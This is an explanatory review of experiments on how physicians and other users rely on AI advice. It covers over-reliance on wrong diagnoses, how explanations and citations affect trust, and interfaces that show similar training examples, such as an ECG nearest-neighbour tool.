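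In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had thirteen Spanish family physicians hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and randomly showed or hid an AI assistant's suggestions. The assistant generated suggestions even when they were hidden, so the researchers could check the missing baseline of how often physicians made the assistant's mistakes without seeing its suggestions.

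When the assistant was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 56.9% of consultations where they could see the suggestion and 40.4% where they could not. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance (p = 0.09). Most of the matches, which look like over-reliance, would probably have occurred without the suggestion, because the cases were difficult and the physicians and the assistant tended to make the same errors. Overall, the assistant helped physicians, who included the correct diagnosis in their top three in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it.

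Pathologists in a randomised crossover trial showed an even larger gap between matching a wrong answer and being misled by it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of those 120 (77.5%). In 81 of the 93, the pathologist's unassisted diagnosis had already been wrong, and in only 12 did a correct diagnosis become incorrect. But at most 39 of the 120 unassisted diagnoses could have been correct, so the pathologists abandoned at least about 31% of the correct ones.

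The effect can be large even when measured against a baseline. In *AISIM*, whose participants included general practitioners and radiologists, the odds of giving one of the AI's wrong diagnoses were about 3.8 times as high with the tool as without it, even when all three of its top suggestions were wrong.

Physicians also make the opposite error. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 US generalists to write treatment plans for real cases that doctors had referred to specialists. Each physician handled two cases without AI, two with a chatbot and two with any resource they liked. Plans improved when AI was available, but physicians often left out valuable recommendations that the chatbot had made and scored below many AI systems working alone. An open-ended plan may make this error more likely than a yes-or-no question about one diagnosis does, because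 the physician has to pick out and write down each useful suggestion.

### Explanations that accompany wrong advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) examined how explanations affect physicians when the advice is wrong, a question the arrow study had left open. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with GPT-4 advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from scans and typed each answer freely, so they could reject wrong advice and still give a wrong diagnosis.

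Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone and by 7.2 points over the single diagnosis. The list brought no significant improvement over working alone. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same answer at these rates:

| Format of the advice | Agreement with wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 63.3% to 80.0% |
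| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps radiologists catch errors. In the table, radiologists followed wrong advice less often with the reasoning than with the list, but about as often as with a bare diagnosis. The reasoning's advantage over the bare diagnosis must therefore have come largely from something other than catching errors. Part of it came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of patients, compared with 75%). GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong for only four to seven patients in each format, and not always the same ones, so the rates of following wrong advice also depend on which cases it got wrong.

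Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

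In 48 decisions a physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these, or 64.6%. They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, so the cause of this difference is uncertain. A physician who already found the model's answer persuasive may have read its sources more favourably.

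### Experience, obvious errors and feedback

Radiologists' advantage in the 2021 X-ray study fits other evidence on task expertise. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, found that experts and more self-confident people followed wrong AI advice less often. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

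Physicians did much better in an intensive-care simulation (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). Thirty-eight physicians examined a mannequin, chose doses of two treatments for sepsis and then saw an AI's recommended doses. Each physician saw six recommendations, two of them unsafe. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting requests for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

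The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made physicians look better at catching errors than they normally are. The physicians had also committed to their own doses before seeing the AI's, unlike the physicians in the X-ray studies. The experiment did not vary either feature separately, so it cannot show which mattered more. The AI's explanations do not seem to be why physicians caught the errors. The 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data gave more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but they did not give more attention to the explanations beside the unsafe ones.

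Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians could fail to notice an AI tool's errors even after seeing every outcome. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians decided whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients and learned each result immediately. An AI had labelled the patients as highly or only slightly sensitive to a drug, but the labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered in both groups.

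The physicians treated 89.3% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 55.7% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. Because they gave the drug more often to patients labelled highly sensitive, they also saw more recoveries in that group, which seemed to confirm the label. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians generally failed to notice.

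## An interface that shows physicians similar heartbeats

In the X-ray experiments, physicians could check a diagnosis against little besides the image and their own training. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2022), Suresh, Lewis and colleagues designed an interface that also shows past cases the model treats as similar to the current one. The team expected physicians to find such cases easier to judge than a probability or a list of important features, because people often solve new problems by recalling old ones.

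The team built the interface for electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. A neural network sorts single heartbeats into four classes: normal beats and three irregular kinds (ventricular ectopic, supraventricular ectopic and fusion). Ectopic beats start outside the heart's normal pacemaker, either in the ventricles or above them (supraventricular). Fusion beats combine a normal beat with a ventricular one.

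| Class | Share of beats | Accuracy in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.3% | 99.6% |
| Ventricular ectopic | 7.1% | 95.7% |
| Supraventricular ectopic | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Fusion | 0.8% | 70.4% |
| All beats | | 98.3% |

The network's overall accuracy of 98.3% mostly reflects its performance on normal beats. A program that called every beat normal would score about 89%, and the network would score about 84% if the four classes were equally common. It misclassifies about three in ten beats from each of the two rarest classes, which a physician who knew only the overall figure would not expect.

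### From a heartbeat to its neighbours

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each heartbeat, the last hidden layer, just before the network chooses a class, produces 32 numbers that summarise the features the network has learned to use. Suresh and colleagues ran all 81,123 training beats through the network to get these numbers. When a new beat arrives, the interface computes its 32 numbers (*x*) and compares them with those of each training beat (*y*):

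distance = √[(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*x*₃₂ − *y*₃₂)²]

The 50 training beats with the smallest distances to the new beat are its nearest neighbours, and the most common class among them is the prediction. The distance depends on the network's own numbers, so two beats can count as similar even if a physician would not consider them alike. Neighbours that look nothing like the new beat are therefore a sign that either the training data contain few beats like it or the network has learned the wrong features.

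A bar chart on the screen shows how many neighbours belong to each class, and a row of 50 dots, coloured by class, orders them from most to least similar. Above the dots, a plot overlays the waveforms of the neighbours the user selects, starting with the closest five. Similar waveforms look almost like a single line, while dissimilar ones look like a tangle.

In one of the paper's examples, 30 neighbours are supraventricular and 20 are normal. A physician who saw only a probability of 60% would know that the model was unsure, but not why. With the interface, she can select the 15 closest neighbours and find that 12 are supraventricular, 3 are normal, and most look like the new beat. Some normal beats in the training data evidently resemble supraventricular ones. Most of the 15 furthest neighbours have a higher T-wave (the bump in the signal as the heart recovers between beats). She can check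 whether the new beat also has a pronounced T-wave. If it doesn't, she has a reason to accept the supraventricular prediction, and if she can't tell, she can order another test.

An editor lets the user stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the beat. After each edit, a new row of neighbours appears below the old one, with lines linking the beats that appear in both. Physicians can use this to test a guess about the model. For example, supraventricular beats tend to be narrow, so stretching one should bring in more normal neighbours. Physicians can also make small changes that shouldn't affect the prediction and check whether it stays the same.

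### The test with physicians and medical students

Suresh and colleagues recruited 11 physicians and 3 medical students through their own contacts. Each participant tried three versions of the interface over a video call while thinking aloud. The baseline version showed the predicted class, its probability and feature importance, which highlighted the parts of the waveform that most influenced the prediction. The team calculated feature importance with LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's inputs and outputs, then uses the simple model to estimate how much each part matters. The second version showed the neighbours, and the third added the editor. Participants used the first two versions in random order and always used the editor version last.

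Each version showed 12 beats, three from each class, and the model was wrong on four of them. The researchers told participants that the model performed well overall and presented each version as using a different model so that impressions would not carry over from one version to the next.

| Agreement with the model | Baseline | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 64% | 70% | 67% |
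| Wrong predictions | 73% | 48% | 50% |

Participants agreed with wrong predictions slightly more often than right ones when they used the baseline, but agreed with right predictions much more often than wrong ones when they saw the neighbours. They accepted no fewer right predictions with the neighbours than with the baseline, so general suspicion alone doesn't explain the change.

The recordings suggest why the baseline did so badly. Seven of the 14 participants leaned towards the correct class and then convinced themselves that the model's incorrect prediction was right. One of them began to say that a beat was abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and then found features that would fit a normal beat. The highlighting rarely helped, because it showed which part of the beat had influenced the model but not whether the height, width or shape of that part had mattered.

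The neighbours gave participants specific reasons to disagree with a prediction. For one supraventricular beat, most of the neighbours were normal. A participant noticed that the normal ones had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike, but the new beat didn't, and chose the correct class. All 14 participants relied less on predictions when the overlaid waveforms varied a lot.

Neighbours that looked unlike the new beat or seemed mislabelled sometimes confused participants. The physicians who labelled the data had seen the beats before and after each one, whereas the model and the participants were given only a single beat. The rare classes also had too few training beats to fill the list with good matches. Participants did not think of this shortage until the researchers explained it afterwards, so Suresh and colleagues recommend telling users in advance what the training data contain.

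Ten participants used the editor to test guesses about the model, but five at some point could not interpret the result. This usually happened when they expected an edit to produce more neighbours from an irregular class and it produced more from the normal class instead. The medical students often did not know what to test.

An edit that works as expected can also mislead. One participant thought a beat was ventricular partly because it was narrow, and predicted that stretching it would make the neighbours more normal. It did, and the participant became more confident. But another participant pointed out that ventricular beats typically have a broad main spike. The edit confirmed a guess about how the model behaves but could not show whether the medical reasoning was sound.

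### Did the examples make the difference?

The 25-point fall in agreement with wrong predictions is based on 56 judgments per version (14 people judging four wrong predictions each). The paper reports no significance test for the fall, but it gives standard deviations across participants of 23 and 27 points. If we treat the two versions as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 45 points. The fall is probably real for these beats, but its size is very uncertain. The interval also accounts only for differences between participants. With four wrong predictions per version, one or two that were unusually easy to spot could change the result considerably.

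The team counted "not sure" as not agreeing. Participants often stopped short of rejecting a wrong prediction and asked for more information about the patient or the signal. In a hospital, asking for more information could prevent a mistake, but it could also take time and require further tests. Participants who did not agree with a wrong prediction therefore did not necessarily find the right answer, and the paper doesn't report how often they did.

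The comparison was also uneven, because the baseline gave only the probability of the predicted class, while the neighbour version counted the neighbours in every class. Someone who sees 30 supraventricular neighbours and 20 normal ones learns which other answer to consider before looking at any waveforms. The gain may therefore have come partly or even mostly from the counts. A baseline with probabilities for all four classes would have tested this. The study also had no version with the prediction alone, so we can't tell how much the neighbours reduced over-reliance and how much the highlighting increased it.

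The editor brought no visible improvement over the neighbours alone. But participants always used it after practising with the neighbours, and may have been tired by then, so the fixed order could have hidden a benefit or a harm.

### Testing a model before relying on it

The heartbeat interface helps with one prediction at a time. Suresh's next system helps people decide whether a model suits their purposes at all. In *Kaleidoscope* (2023), Suresh, Shanmugam and colleagues applied it to the moderation of online comments. A user picks a few comments of a kind that matters in their community, and the system retrieves others that are close to them in a language model's internal representation. The user keeps the ones that fit and repeats the search until the group is large and varied enough. They then state how a moderation model should treat the group and test whether it does. In the paper's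 worked example, a model flagged only 34.2% of 187 comments insulting moderators.

Ten Reddit users and three Reddit moderators tried the system. One participant found that a model caught 98% of personal attacks but only 8% of comments about piracy, and concluded that it might suit one of his communities but not another. Another participant added "Yes, I'm gay" to the end of harmless comments, which raised the probability of removal by 26.2% in one model and 52.4% in a second model. An overall accuracy figure would hide such weaknesses, just as the 98.3% figure hid the trouble with rare heartbeats. The team did not measure whether participants then relied on the models more appropriately, because it thought such measurements would mean little until people had used the system for longer.

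### Larger and later studies

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) provided early support for examples. In the study, 26 people predicted incomes and classified biographies with an AI's help. Showing them feature importance did not improve their decisions and led them to over-rely on the AI. Showing them two similar training cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer, reduced over-reliance and let them outperform both the AI and their own unaided work. The true answers matter because they can show that the model was wrong about a similar case. Examples also interfered less with people's own first impressions.

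Like the heartbeat test, this study was limited by its small size and by having participants think aloud, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may have made people engage more deeply than they otherwise would. Most participants also had experience with machine learning.

A larger experiment, reported in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), found nearly the opposite. In it, 274 people identified birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with a suggestion from an AI that was right about seven of them. Participants saw no explanation, feature importance, the two nearest neighbours, or a combination of feature importance and neighbours.

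| Explanation | Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 41.1% |
| Feature importance | 83.7% | 33.1% |
| Examples | 79.3% | 49.0% |
| Both | 72.7% | 50.4% |

The examples seem to have made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Taken together, the two groups that saw examples kept significantly fewer correct answers than the group that saw no explanation. They also accepted correct advice significantly more often than the feature-importance group. These effects largely cancelled out, and final accuracy was between 63.4% and 66.9% in all four groups.

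In a second task, participants guessed what the AI would suggest. When the AI was wrong, good examples helped them guess its answer more than good feature importance did. People can therefore understand what a model is doing and still accept its wrong answers.

The examples in this experiment had no labels. The heartbeat interface uses colour to show when neighbours belong to different classes, and the cases in Chen and colleagues' study came with true answers. Two unlabelled photographs of similar birds give less reason for doubt, and may look like evidence for whatever the AI has suggested. But the experiments also differed in task, participants and procedure, so the missing labels may not explain the difference in results.

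How a system chooses its examples also matters. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) showed 98 English speakers handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Participants judged whether a model had classified each of 36 digits correctly, and it had misclassified half. Beside each digit, they saw three training examples from the class the model had predicted. One group saw the digit's nearest neighbours, and the other saw examples chosen to be typical of the class.

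Nearest neighbours can make a model's mistake look reasonable. If the model mistakes an odd-looking 4 for a 5, the 5s closest to it will probably be odd-looking too. Typical 5s make the mismatch easier to see. Ford and Keane's participants rated how correct the model seemed on a five-point scale. They gave its wrong readings 2.49 with typical examples and 2.83 with nearest neighbours, a significant difference, while their ratings of right readings were almost identical (4.33 and 4.35). The study had no group without examples, so it shows that typical examples worked better than nearest neighbours, but not that either works better than no examples. The heartbeat interface avoids part of the problem by taking neighbours from every class, including those the model did not predict.

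In the largest of these experiments, examples made little difference. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to approve or reject loan applications. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and others saw the prediction with one of four kinds of explanation. None of the explanations improved accuracy by the study's strict threshold for significance, and examples were further from meeting it than feature importance or counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the model to decide differently. The AI's stated confidence mattered more, as people followed the AI significantly more often when its confidence was high. Cau and Spano also cite a 2023 stock-trading experiment in which people shown examples were more likely to follow a confident but wrong AI than people shown feature-based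 or rule-based explanations.

Two studies tested the idea on medical images. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, nine readers diagnosed skin lesions, and their average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9% when they could see similar past images. But someone who always chose the most common diagnosis among the retrieved images would have scored about 89%, so readers could have improved just by following the majority, without getting better at recognizing when it was wrong.

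In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the prediction from that of the examples. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of training images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, though the second drop could easily be due to chance. The explanation also had no significant effect on trust or on how appropriately clinicians relied on the model.

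Individual results varied widely around these averages. One clinician agreed with the model on 49% of images without the explanations and 98% with them, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians made larger errors with the explanations than without. Those who later said the explanations had helped did tend to improve, but nothing the team recorded beforehand, including experience, predicted who would benefit.
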